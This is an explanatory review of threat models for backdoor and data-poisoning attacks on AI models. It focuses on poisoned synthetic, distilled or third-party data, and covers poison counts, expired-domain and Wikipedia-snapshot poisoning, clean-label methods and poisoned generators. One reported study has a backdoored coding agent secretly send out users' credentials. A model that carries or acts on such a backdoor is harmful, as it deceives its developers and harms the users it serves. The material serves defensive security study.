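# Threat models for backdoor attacks through third-party or synthetic training data

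## What is a backdoor, and what does a threat model have to specify?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, phrase or topic, that an attacker chose beforehand. Otherwise the model behaves normally. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model does what they want. Much of the research assumes an attacker who tampers with the victim's own dataset or training code. But developers now also train on outside material, including text and images generated by other companies' models, and an attacker may reach a model through that material instead. Whether this makes the attack easier or harder depends on who the attacker is, what they want, what they can change and what they know. A threat model specifies these assumptions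 about the attacker.

### How a few examples create a backdoor

A model is, in effect, a very long list of numbers. For each training example, a program runs the model, compares its output with the answer in the dataset, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. An image classifier learns to label pictures this way. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), first on an enormous body of general text (pretraining) and then often on a smaller set of questions with good answers (fine-tuning). Training doesn't specify which features of an example matter, so the model tends to learn any feature that reduces the error by helping to predict the answer.

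An attacker could plant a backdoor in a dataset of 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs by pasting a small yellow square onto 50 of the cats and changing their labels to "dog". The square then predicts "dog" perfectly, so the classifier learns to use it just as it would a natural clue such as floppy ears. None of the other 9,950 photographs contains the square, so nothing in them contradicts the association. The trained classifier sorts ordinary photographs as well as it would have without the attack, but it labels a cat with a yellow square "dog". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, describes this mechanism in early backdoor attacks on image classifiers. It also reports that defenders cannot distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data unless they assume something about the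 attack.

An attacker can succeed with a small number of poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents teaching the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 such documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text, so a low percentage of poisoned data is little reassurance. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. However, gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

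### What is not a backdoor

A backdoor barely changes a model's scores on standard accuracy measures. Vassilev and colleagues note that these measures usually expose availability poisoning, which lowers a model's performance for everyone. One early attack of this kind hid long runs of ordinary words in spam, so that the spam filter began to flag legitimate mail.

An unconditional bias is also easier to detect than a backdoor. If a model praises one brand of laptop in every answer, a tester will see it in the first few transcripts, but a backdoored model that does so only after a certain phrase will pass the same test.

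The distinction between backdoors and other data poisoning is less clear when the trigger is a topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) separates older attacks, which are triggered by rare tokens, from semantic ones, which are triggered by the meaning of the input. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) made a model speak well of a named politician whenever he came up, and classed this as data poisoning, separate from their backdoor experiments. Under the definition above it counts as a backdoor, since the model behaves normally on every other subject. It is much easier to find than a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because a tester only has to ask about the politician.

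### Synthetic data, and a firm that buys its answers

Synthetic data is data that a model produced, rather than data that people wrote, photographed or measured. The model that produces it is the generator, and the model that trains on it is the downstream model.

One reason to use synthetic data is cost. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes the practice as well established in the stages after pretraining, where human annotation is expensive or slow. Another reason is that good text is scarce. Nvidia wanted more of it than the web supplied, so it had a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrite web pages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that one such step produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. The World Economic Forum (2025) also lists privacy, since artificial records can replace records about real people. Some developers mainly want control over content.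 *It's All Training* (2026) presents a dataset of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens generated from 58,000 Wikipedia articles, which let its makers choose the facts their models would memorise.

The remaining reason is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. In sequence distillation, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it as the correct answer. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) notes that this is often assumed to be the cheaper method. Logit distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose a teacher, partway through a sentence about Australia's capital, gives "Canberra" a probability of 90%, "Sydney" 8% and everything else 2%. Sequence distillation gives the student only one word, most likely "Canberra", while logit distillation gives it the whole distribution. The distribution contains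 far more information per word, but the student's developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as increasingly generating the instructions, dialogues and reasoning traces that train other models. In *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), which documents an open medical model, synthetic material makes up about 64% of the examples and 71% of the tokens. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists fine-tuning data from models by DeepSeek, MiniMax, OpenAI and others, including some 370,000 conversations in which a DeepSeek model operated a computer terminal. The data also includes about 21,700 examples from a public synthetic dataset, which Nvidia filtered for licensing but did not regenerate. The supply chain can be longer, as in *EngGPT2* (2026), whose model was trained on an Nvidia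 instruction dataset that Nvidia had produced with Qwen and DeepSeek models.

An overall share is harder to give because developers disclose so little. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the pretraining documents of 41 model releases, and only three met the criterion for describing which domains the data came from.

Suppose a firm wants an assistant for its customers. It collects 50,000 questions, sends each one to a language model that another company trained, and fine-tunes its own model on the resulting question-and-answer pairs. This is sequence distillation, with the outside model as teacher. The firm never sees how the teacher was trained. Liang and colleagues study nearly the same arrangement, in which one party trains a model on poisoned data and a second party trains a new model on the first model's answers to questions from public datasets, real users or paid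 writers.

### Counting an attack

Suppose someone has poisoned the generator in the firm's case. Four rates describe the situation, each with its own denominator. The numbers are made up, except the 2% poisoning rate, which Liang and colleagues used in their main experiments.

| Rate | Counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 100 poisoned examples | 5,000 examples in the generator's training set | 2% |
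| Attack success rate | 180 answers with the target behaviour | 200 test questions with the trigger | 90% |
| False trigger rate | 1 answer with the target behaviour | 2,000 test questions without the trigger | 0.05% |
| Infection rate | 30 pairs with the attacker's content | 50,000 pairs the generator wrote for the firm | 0.06% |

An attack can partly succeed. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate as an average of scores between 0 and 1, so three answers that score 1, 0.5 and 0 for hostility would give 50%. The 90% in the table is the rate for the generator. The firm's assistant is a different model, so someone has to measure its rate separately.

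Papers often report the complement of the false trigger rate, which is the share of untriggered inputs on which the model behaves normally. Souly and colleagues call this "clean accuracy", and here it would be 99.95%. They add a stricter test with inputs that only resemble the trigger, since an imprecise backdoor will activate on those too.

The infection rate follows from the others once the share of the firm's questions that happen to contain the trigger is known. Call that share *q*, and take the attacker's content to be the target behaviour itself:

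$$\text{infection rate} = q \times \text{attack success rate} + (1-q) \times \text{false trigger rate}$$

If 5 of the 50,000 questions contain the trigger, the first term gives 4 or 5 infected pairs and the second gives about 25, which add up to the 30 in the table. Only the first 4 or 5 contain both the trigger and the behaviour. The other 25 show the behaviour without the trigger, so if they teach the assistant anything, it is a weak tendency to produce the behaviour whether or not the trigger is present. The infection rate alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a backdoor can reach the downstream model.

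A clean-label attack is one in which every poisoned example keeps its correct label. In the cat-and-dog dataset, a reviewer who relabels all 10,000 photographs will find 50 errors. If the attacker had instead pasted the yellow square onto 50 dogs and kept the label "dog", the reviewer would find none. But the backdoor would be harder to plant, because the dogs already look like dogs and the square adds little to the prediction. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but consider them more realistic because attackers often supply data that someone else labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, and antivirus software then labels it.

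The idea is less precise for free text, since a question can have many acceptable answers. The nearest equivalent in the firm's case would be an infected pair whose answer a careful reader would approve.

### What a threat model has to pin down

The attacker's **goal** is to produce a target behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request or recommending a product, while staying hidden, which means a high attack success rate and a false trigger rate near zero. The goal should also specify the intended victim. *ConfGuard* (2025) separates backdoors that the attacker sets off, to embarrass a provider or misuse its system, from backdoors that ordinary users set off unknowingly because the trigger is a common word. An attacker who wants to mislead the firm's customers about a rival product needs a trigger that customers will type.

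**Role** is the attacker's place in the supply chain. They might work for the company that trained the generator, have written some of its training data as a contractor, or have published a dataset that the company downloaded. The role largely determines the **access**, meaning what the attacker can change. Vassilev and colleagues list control over training data, labels, the model, its source code and its later inputs, plus the ability to query it. They observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and later inputs, because someone has to present the trigger. If the trigger is a common word or topic, the attacker needs less control over inputs, since the customers present it themselves.

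Access also includes how much data the attacker can change. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples however they like, but concede that it is less well studied how practical this is for fine-tuning data.

**Knowledge** ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the training settings, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing. White-box assumptions are useful for testing a defence against the worst case, but few real attackers know this much. Papers can also assume such knowledge without saying so. Fendley and colleagues point out that many data-poisoning papers let the attacker know the victim's training procedure, and therefore test the attack repeatedly until it works. In the running example, the attacker might or might not know which questions the firm will ask, which model it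 will fine-tune, and how it filters the answers.

A usable threat model also specifies what the **victim** controls. The firm picks the questions, can discard answers it dislikes, can mix in pairs its own staff wrote, and can continue training on clean data afterwards. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, further clean training slowly weakened it, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Control over the questions may matter more than clean training. In Liang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has no say in what the second party asks.

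These entries determine which experiments apply to the firm. An attacker who can write 2% of its fine-tuning data can place 1,000 pairs that each contain both the trigger and the behaviour. If the attacker has poisoned only the generator, the data will contain only the pairs that the firm's own questions happen to elicit, which was 4 or 5 in the invented case.

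## What do conventional data-poisoning threat models assume?

Conventional threat models differ mainly in how much of the victim's training the attacker controls. Fendley and colleagues separate data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples and the victim trains on them using its own procedure, from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Researchers call both "poisoning", so readers can easily mistake an attack that requires control of the training code for one that requires only a few bad examples.

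Their review describes an attack by four choices the attacker makes: which examples to poison, how to add the trigger, what behaviour to teach, and how the poison reaches the victim. It also lists six measures of the result: success rate, performance on clean inputs, efficiency (how little data the attacker must poison), persistence through further training, clean labels and stealth. The NIST (2025) taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by when they occur in a model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The table below applies similar headings to four standard attackers, from strongest to weakest.

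| Attacker | Can change | Has to know | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model for the victim | Training data, labels, training settings and the finished weights | The model's design and its task | At any point before delivering the model |
| Adds examples and chooses their labels | A small number of training examples | The task and the label to imitate | Before training |
| Adds examples that look correctly labelled | The content of a small number of examples | Enough to train a similar classifier on similar data | Before training |
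| Publishes on the web | Pages or images that a dataset collects | Which addresses the dataset lists, and sometimes when it collects them | Before the victim downloads the data, or just before a scheduled snapshot |

### Control of the whole training process

In 2017 few businesses had the hardware to train a large image classifier, so many paid a cloud provider to train one or adapted a published model. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked in *BadNets* what a dishonest provider could do. In their threat model, a user sends a network design to a trainer, who returns the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The user then tests the model on held-back examples and accepts it if it is accurate enough. The trainer never sees those examples and can't change the network's design, but can do anything else, including mislabel training data, alter training settings and set weights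 by hand.

The user's test gave no protection. Gu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits correctly but to report the next digit up whenever a small pattern appeared in the corner of the image. It misread more than 99% of the marked images, while its error rate on clean ones was 0.48%, slightly better than the 0.50% of a network without the backdoor. They then trained a detector for American traffic signs that misread more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the stop signs carried a sticker. It also misread a real stop sign near their office with a note stuck on it.

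Gu and colleagues planted these backdoors mainly by poisoning the data, as in the cat-and-dog example, but they also used their control over training and the weights. In some of the digit experiments, they had to change the training settings before training worked properly. Direct access to the weights, which an attacker who only supplies data doesn't have, helped in a harder test, where a user downloads the backdoored American detector and retrains its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The resulting model correctly classified 61.6% of Swedish signs with the trigger, compared with 70.2% for a model built from a detector without the backdoor. They then found the neurons that responded to the trigger and strengthened the connections into them, which lowered the figure to 45.1% but also somewhat reduced accuracy on clean signs.

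### Control of some examples and their labels

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the attacker almost none of these powers. The attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data, and can only add a few labelled examples. In the paper's example, a company replaces its door badges with face recognition. An insider adds photographs of people wearing a certain pair of glasses and labels them as an employee who can open every door. Once the company has trained its system, anyone wearing the glasses can get in.

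For triggers of this kind, about 50 poisoned photographs in a training set of some 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. Five were enough when the attacker only wanted the system to accept close variants of one image. The attacker needs very little knowledge but does need access to the dataset, which Chen and colleagues assume would come from one compromised member of the data-collection team.

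The wrong labels also make the attack easier to detect. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that some of the mislabelled examples can be found with little work. They poisoned 100 images in a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and ranked the whole set by how badly each label fitted the classifier's prediction. The worst 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, many of them obviously mislabelled to a person looking through them.

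### Control of examples with correct labels

Turner and colleagues note that the clean-label attacks that existed in 2019 were designed to make a model misclassify particular test images, whereas they wanted a clean-label backdoor that would work on any image. The obvious method, putting the trigger on images that already belong to the target class, failed because the trigger adds little to a correctly labelled image, as with the yellow square on the dog. Even when they marked a quarter of the images in a class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

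Their solution was to make the poisoned pictures harder to recognise. In the more effective of two versions, the attacker trains a separate classifier and uses it to find a small change that confuses it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x', y, \theta)$$

Here *x* is the original picture, *y* its correct label, and *L* the error of the attacker's classifier, whose weights are *θ*. The attacker picks the picture *x′* with the highest error among those that differ from *x* by at most a small amount *ε*, then adds the trigger and keeps the correct label. A person still sees a bird, but the features a network would normally use no longer indicate that label, so the trigger becomes the easiest clue to learn. Consistent with this explanation, the trained models had low error on the poisoned pictures with the trigger in place and high error once Turner and colleagues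 removed it.

With 75 such pictures, or 0.15% of the dataset, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the classes. A fainter trigger, tested under more realistic training conditions, needed at least 300. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not noticeably change.

An attacker who keeps the labels correct needs more knowledge. Turner and colleagues generally assume the attacker knows the network's design and training procedure and has access to similar data. They argue that this is reasonable because most developers use the same few designs and public datasets exist for most subjects. They also tested an attacker who had only a different dataset and a different type of network. The attack was weaker but still worked far better than marking otherwise unaltered pictures.

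### Only the ability to publish

All of these attackers can tamper with the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers had assumed this ability, and said they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They looked for a way that a poorly funded outsider could tamper with such a dataset without inside knowledge or help from the people who maintain or download the data.

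One poisoning attack exploits expired web domains. Maintainers of large image datasets often can't distribute the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Instead, they publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. Some of the listed domains later expire, and anyone can buy them. The new owner can then serve any image to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address. The attacker doesn't need to know when the download will happen. They can't edit the captions, but they can choose domains whose captions suit the attack and serve unrelated images from them.

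Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of the domains hosting their images had lapsed.

The other way works on Wikipedia, where editors revert vandalism within minutes on average. Many developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the official snapshot process copies articles in a documented, predictable order. An attacker can therefore work out to the minute when that process will copy a given article and make a malicious edit just beforehand. Moderators will soon undo the edit on the live site, but it stays in the snapshot. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work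 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset.

These prices and percentages are from 2022 and 2023. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten image datasets, and six began to publish a cryptographic hash of each image so that users can detect whether it has changed. This check also rejects images that a website has merely resized. For Wikipedia, they proposed taking snapshots in random order, or holding edits back until trusted moderators have had time to revert them.

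### Scenarios for language models

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes three scenarios that differ in who is responsible for the bad data. In malicious fine-tuning, a customer of a company that lets people fine-tune its model hides harmful examples among innocuous ones to get past the company's moderation and remove the model's safeguards. In intentional contamination, which is closer to the web attacks above, an attacker posts harmful material where developers are likely to collect it. In imperfect curation, nobody intends any harm. A company wants a politically balanced model for editing news, but the articles it has gathered happen to lean one way.

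Bowen and colleagues built a training set of 5,000 examples for each scenario, with at most 100 (2%) of them harmful. They fine-tuned 24 open models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, except in Google's Gemma 2 family, where smaller models probably did. Only the contamination dataset contained a backdoor, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a later year. The evidence on how model size affected that behaviour was suggestive but inconclusive.

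The contamination experiment is also easier for the attacker than the scenario it is based on. In the scenario, a developer's web crawler has to find the harmful pages among billions of others, and the pages have to pass the developer's filters. The experiment puts the examples directly into a small fine-tuning set, so it measures the effect of poisoned data that reaches training, but not how likely the data is to get there.

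### How much poison does an attacker need?

Early papers usually measured poison as a share of the training data. Gu and colleagues reported that their digit attack succeeded even when backdoored images made up only 10% of the set, and Chen and colleagues gave 20% as an example of what earlier poisoning research assumed. The 10% figure was not a minimum. An attacker who runs the whole training process has little reason to use less poison, and when Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on their 50,000 photographs, about 75 mislabelled ones were enough.

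For language models, even a small share of the training data can be an implausible amount of text for an attacker to supply. In a 2024 pretraining study, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of the data. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length they used. In their experiments, 250 documents totaling 420,000 tokens were enough for the attack to work. Larger models would be safer if attackers needed a fixed share of the data, because nobody could write enough poison, but they are more exposed if attackers need a fixed number of documents, since a bigger dataset offers more places to insert them.

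To find out which is true, Souly and colleagues compared models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing the 72 models mentioned earlier.

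Every poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a string of random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless backdoor because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be measured at that stage, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

They measured gibberish by perplexity, which rises as the words in a text become harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with an increase of more than 200. The backdoor also tended to appear after a model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came in between.

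The pattern held for a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Training adjusts the model once per batch of examples, and the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. The pattern also held in their fine-tuning experiments, which used a more dangerous backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests.

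The pretraining results cover only simple behaviours and may not carry over to finished products. The main experiments did not test whether the backdoors survive assistant training. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues report that their backdoors did not survive it, but they caution that they used fairly small models and a less realistic version of that training. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish persisted through assistant training, but those that make it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they did not plant the backdoors during pretraining.

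Souly and colleagues also placed the poisoned documents in the dataset themselves. In a summary of the study, the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part, argues that the finding is therefore of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty has always been getting their material into a training set. It adds that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. This argument is reasonable when a crawler is hard to predict, but less reassuring where Carlini and colleagues' methods work, because those let an attacker know in advance which content a dataset will include.

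Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested the count on a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned models that carry out software tasks by issuing commands. When the trigger is present, the model does the task correctly but also issues a command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning it in its reply. Their attacker trains and publishes the model, which is as much control as Gu and colleagues allowed. But their experiment on quantity varied only the data, so it also applies to weaker attackers.

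They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data was a poor predictor of success. Of the runs with 25–35% poison, 22 of 48 installed the backdoor, but only 6 of 17 did so at 35–45%. Chance played a large part near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%, and nothing in the training error distinguished them.

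Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a larger clean dataset gives no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their data can't fully establish this, because they never diluted the poison very far. Even with the maximum of 3,181 benign examples, 750 poisoned ones make up 19% of the total. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments provide better evidence, because they increased the clean data a hundredfold. However, some experiments with synthetic data have found that the proportion of poisoned examples does matter.

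The balance between poisoned and benign examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors had a false trigger rate of 2% or less, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Many models in the second group sent off credentials during ordinary requests. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs enough benign data as well as enough poisoned data.

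The number of poisoned examples needed varies between attacks. Chen and colleagues needed about 50 photographs, Souly and colleagues no more than 250 documents, and Pallakonda and colleagues around 1,000 conversations. The last figure may be higher because the behaviour was harder to teach, but the models and training methods also differed. But for a given behaviour and training method, the number needed barely grows as clean data is added.

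### The attacker chooses the poisoned examples

Except for imperfect curation, which has no attacker, these threat models all assume that the attacker chooses the exact poisoned examples that reach the victim. The trainer in Gu and colleagues' threat model and the insider in Chen and colleagues' put the examples into the dataset directly. The buyer of an expired domain decides which image the server returns, and a Wikipedia vandal decides what the snapshot will record. Fendley and colleagues even define the poison set as the data points that the attacker selects.

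An attacker with exact control can pair the trigger with the target behaviour in every poisoned example, make as many examples as the attack requires, and test them beforehand on a similar model. Turner and colleagues' attack depends most heavily on this control because they adjust each picture pixel by pixel. Developers often crop and flip training images at random to add variety. When Turner and colleagues made this small change to the victim's training, a trigger in one corner of the picture became almost useless, and they had to redesign it to survive the cropping and flipping. They could do so because they knew how the victim would alter each picture and still decided what it contained, whereas an attacker who has poisoned only a generator does not write the examples that the victim trains on.

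## How do the attacker's role, access and knowledge differ when the data come from outside?

Some outside attackers have the same exact control over the data as the conventional poisoner, taken here as someone who slips examples into the victim's own training set. Someone who sells a finished dataset has chosen every example in it, but someone who has tampered with a generator depends on what the victim asks it to produce. The table compares seven outside attackers with the conventional poisoner. A misaligned generator (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could also cause the harm without a human attacker, if its data reflected those aims.

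| Attacker | Can change | Has to guess | Victim still controls | Last chance to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional poisoner | A few exact examples in the victim's training set | The victim's model and training settings | Its other data, filters, model and training | Just before training |
| Vendor of a dataset | Every example and label in the product | The buyer's filters, model and other data | Filters, other data, model and training | Delivery of the data or an update |
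| Republisher of someone else's dataset | Every example and label in the altered copy | The same, and sometimes how the owner made the original | The same, plus a possible comparison with the original | The victim's download |
| Publisher of a downloadable generator | The generator's weights | Prompts, filters and downstream model | Prompts, filters, other data, model and training | The victim's download |
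| Operator of a hosted generator | Every answer, separately for each customer | Filters and downstream model, but not prompts | Prompts, filters, other data, model and training | The last answer the victim requests |
| Outsider who poisoned an honest generator's training data | A small part of that data | How the developer filters and trains the generator, then prompts, filters and downstream model | Prompts, filters, other data, model and training | When the developer stops collecting data |
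| Someone who influences only the prompts | Some of the prompts | Which generator answers, how it answers, and the filters | The generator, other prompts, filters, model and training | When the victim sends the prompts |
| Insider at a data owner or provider | Real records, generator settings or finished data, depending on the job | The recipient's checks and what the data are for | Filters, model and training, but often without the real records to compare | Release of the data |

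All eight also need someone to present the trigger to the finished model, which is harder the further removed the attacker is from its deployment. The insider in Chen and colleagues' example could put on the glasses and walk up to the door. The publisher of a generator may never learn which products contain a model trained on its output, let alone have an account on one. Such an attacker has more reason to choose a common word or topic that ordinary users will enter themselves, despite the greater risk of discovery.

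### Finished datasets

When a vendor poisons a dataset, the attack is ordinary data poisoning carried out by a different party. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) listed third-party datasets as one of three standard settings for a backdoor, alongside third-party training platforms and third-party models. In that setting, the attacker controls only the training set. The victim can clean the data and controls the training procedure, the model and the handling of inputs after deployment. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) still uses this threat model, with an attacker who can alter the data in any way before release but knows nothing about the buyer's model.

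A vendor has more control over the data than many conventional poisoners. The insider in Chen and colleagues' attack could add only a few photographs, while a vendor can alter as many examples as it likes and test the result on its own model before delivery. The buyer can dilute the vendor's data with other data, but this gives little protection if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found.

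An outside labelling service has narrower access. MITRE D3FEND's *Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that companies often hire such services to label private datasets, and that an attacker can poison the data at that stage by changing labels. This is the reverse of a clean-label attack, because the attacker controls the labels but not the pictures. A dishonest labeller can't add a trigger such as a yellow square to a photograph of a cat, so the trigger would have to be something already in the photographs, such as a red collar.

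Another entry, MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, covers both new datasets and altered copies of existing ones. *Dark Distillation* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who intercepts an honest owner's dataset, adds a backdoor and passes it on. The dataset is a small set of synthetic images that condenses a much larger set of real ones. The attacker doesn't have the real images or know how the owner condensed them or what model the user will train. Yang and colleagues consider this more realistic than earlier work in which the owner is the attacker, because owners are unlikely to sabotage their own data. That is reasonable for an owner with a reputation to protect, but less so for an anonymous account on a sharing site.

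The republisher still picks the exact examples, so the attack is conventional, but the defence differs. An honest owner can publish a cryptographic hash of the dataset, and NIST recommends that users check downloads against one. An altered copy won't match, provided that the user gets the hash from the owner and not from the page that offers the copy. The check is useless against a dishonest vendor, because a matching hash shows only that the buyer received what the vendor released.

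### Generators that the victim downloads

Li and colleagues ranked their three settings by the attacker's power, which grows from datasets to platforms to models as the victim's power shrinks. A poisoned generator doesn't fit this ranking. Its publisher controls an entire model, as in the model setting, but the victim never deploys that model and keeps control of its own training data, procedure and model, as in the dataset setting. Unlike in conventional poisoning, the attacker doesn't write the training examples, and the victim's own requests help determine them.

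In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker publishes an image generator that adds a hidden trigger to every image of one class of object. The victim requests images of ordinary things, such as a golf ball, and trains a classifier on them, possibly with clean photographs mixed in. The attacker does not interfere with the training. Lu and colleagues say they are the first to define a threat model in which the generative data pipeline carries the backdoor.

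Three years earlier, however, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, had planted a backdoor through a supplied image generator. Developers often enlarge a training set by adding varied copies of its pictures, a practice called augmentation, and many use other people's software to do it. One of the paper's attacks used a generator that turns a picture of a handwritten digit into a new picture with the same label. The attacker's version worked normally except that it turned some 1s into 0s carrying the trigger, so the classifier trained on 0s that carried the trigger but were labelled "1". The attacker could handle individual pictures during training but could not observe the victim's model.

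This attack isn't clean-label in the sense used here, because anyone who looked at the pictures would see zeros labelled as ones. Rance and colleagues call it clean-label because the attacker changes no labels. Their argument about where a defender would look is better. The starting dataset is clean and the software contains no suspicious code, since the backdoor is in the generator's weights. It is visible only in the generated pictures, which usually go straight into training without anyone looking at them.

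A publisher has to guess what the victim will ask for. This is easy with an image classifier, since a developer who wants more pictures of dogs will ask for dogs. It is harder when the trigger has to appear in material the victim supplies. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), the attacker controls all of the teacher's training but none of the student's, and the backdoor can pass to the student only if the trigger occurs naturally in the victim's clean data. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) addresses this problem in language models by choosing trigger words that suit the datasets a victim might use.

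The publisher can also reduce the guesswork by supplying the prompts along with the model. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the teacher is a poisoned model on a third-party platform and that the victim may train on data from the same publisher. A related paper on models that handle images, *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), considers two attackers separately. One controls the teacher and some of the inputs, while the other controls only the teacher and the developer uses clean public data. A result for one attacker doesn't automatically apply to the other, even though both have published the same kind of model.

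A downloaded generator is fixed, which helps the victim. The publisher can offer a new version but can't change the victim's copy or see what the victim does with it. The victim can produce a million test outputs, compare its copy with other people's, and repeat a suspicious request as often as it likes. If any user finds a backdoor, everyone with the same file knows they have it too.

Nobody can reliably find a backdoor by inspecting a model's billions of weights. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, the SafeTensors file format helps stop model files from running hidden code but does nothing about a model that behaves maliciously. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, has introduced digital signatures and automatic scanning, but adoption is limited and platforms share no standard way to verify a model. Even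 a valid signature shows only who released the model. Signatures can therefore expose altered copies of existing models but not new models published by the attacker, both of which MITRE D3FEND includes under *Publish Poisoned Models*.

### Generators that someone else hosts

The operator of a hosted generator has to guess much less because they see every prompt before returning an answer. They can decide which questions to answer maliciously, and could choose the trigger after seeing which words and topics are common in the victim's questions. The victim still decides what to ask, but the operator can write each answer, which gives them nearly as much control as a dataset vendor has.

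The operator of a hosted service can also give one customer answers from a poisoned model and everyone else answers from a clean one. A poisoned model that users download has to behave the same way for everyone who gives it the same input and settings, including researchers looking for backdoors. Outside testing of a hosted service is therefore less reassuring, because a clean result covers only the answers the tester received at the time.

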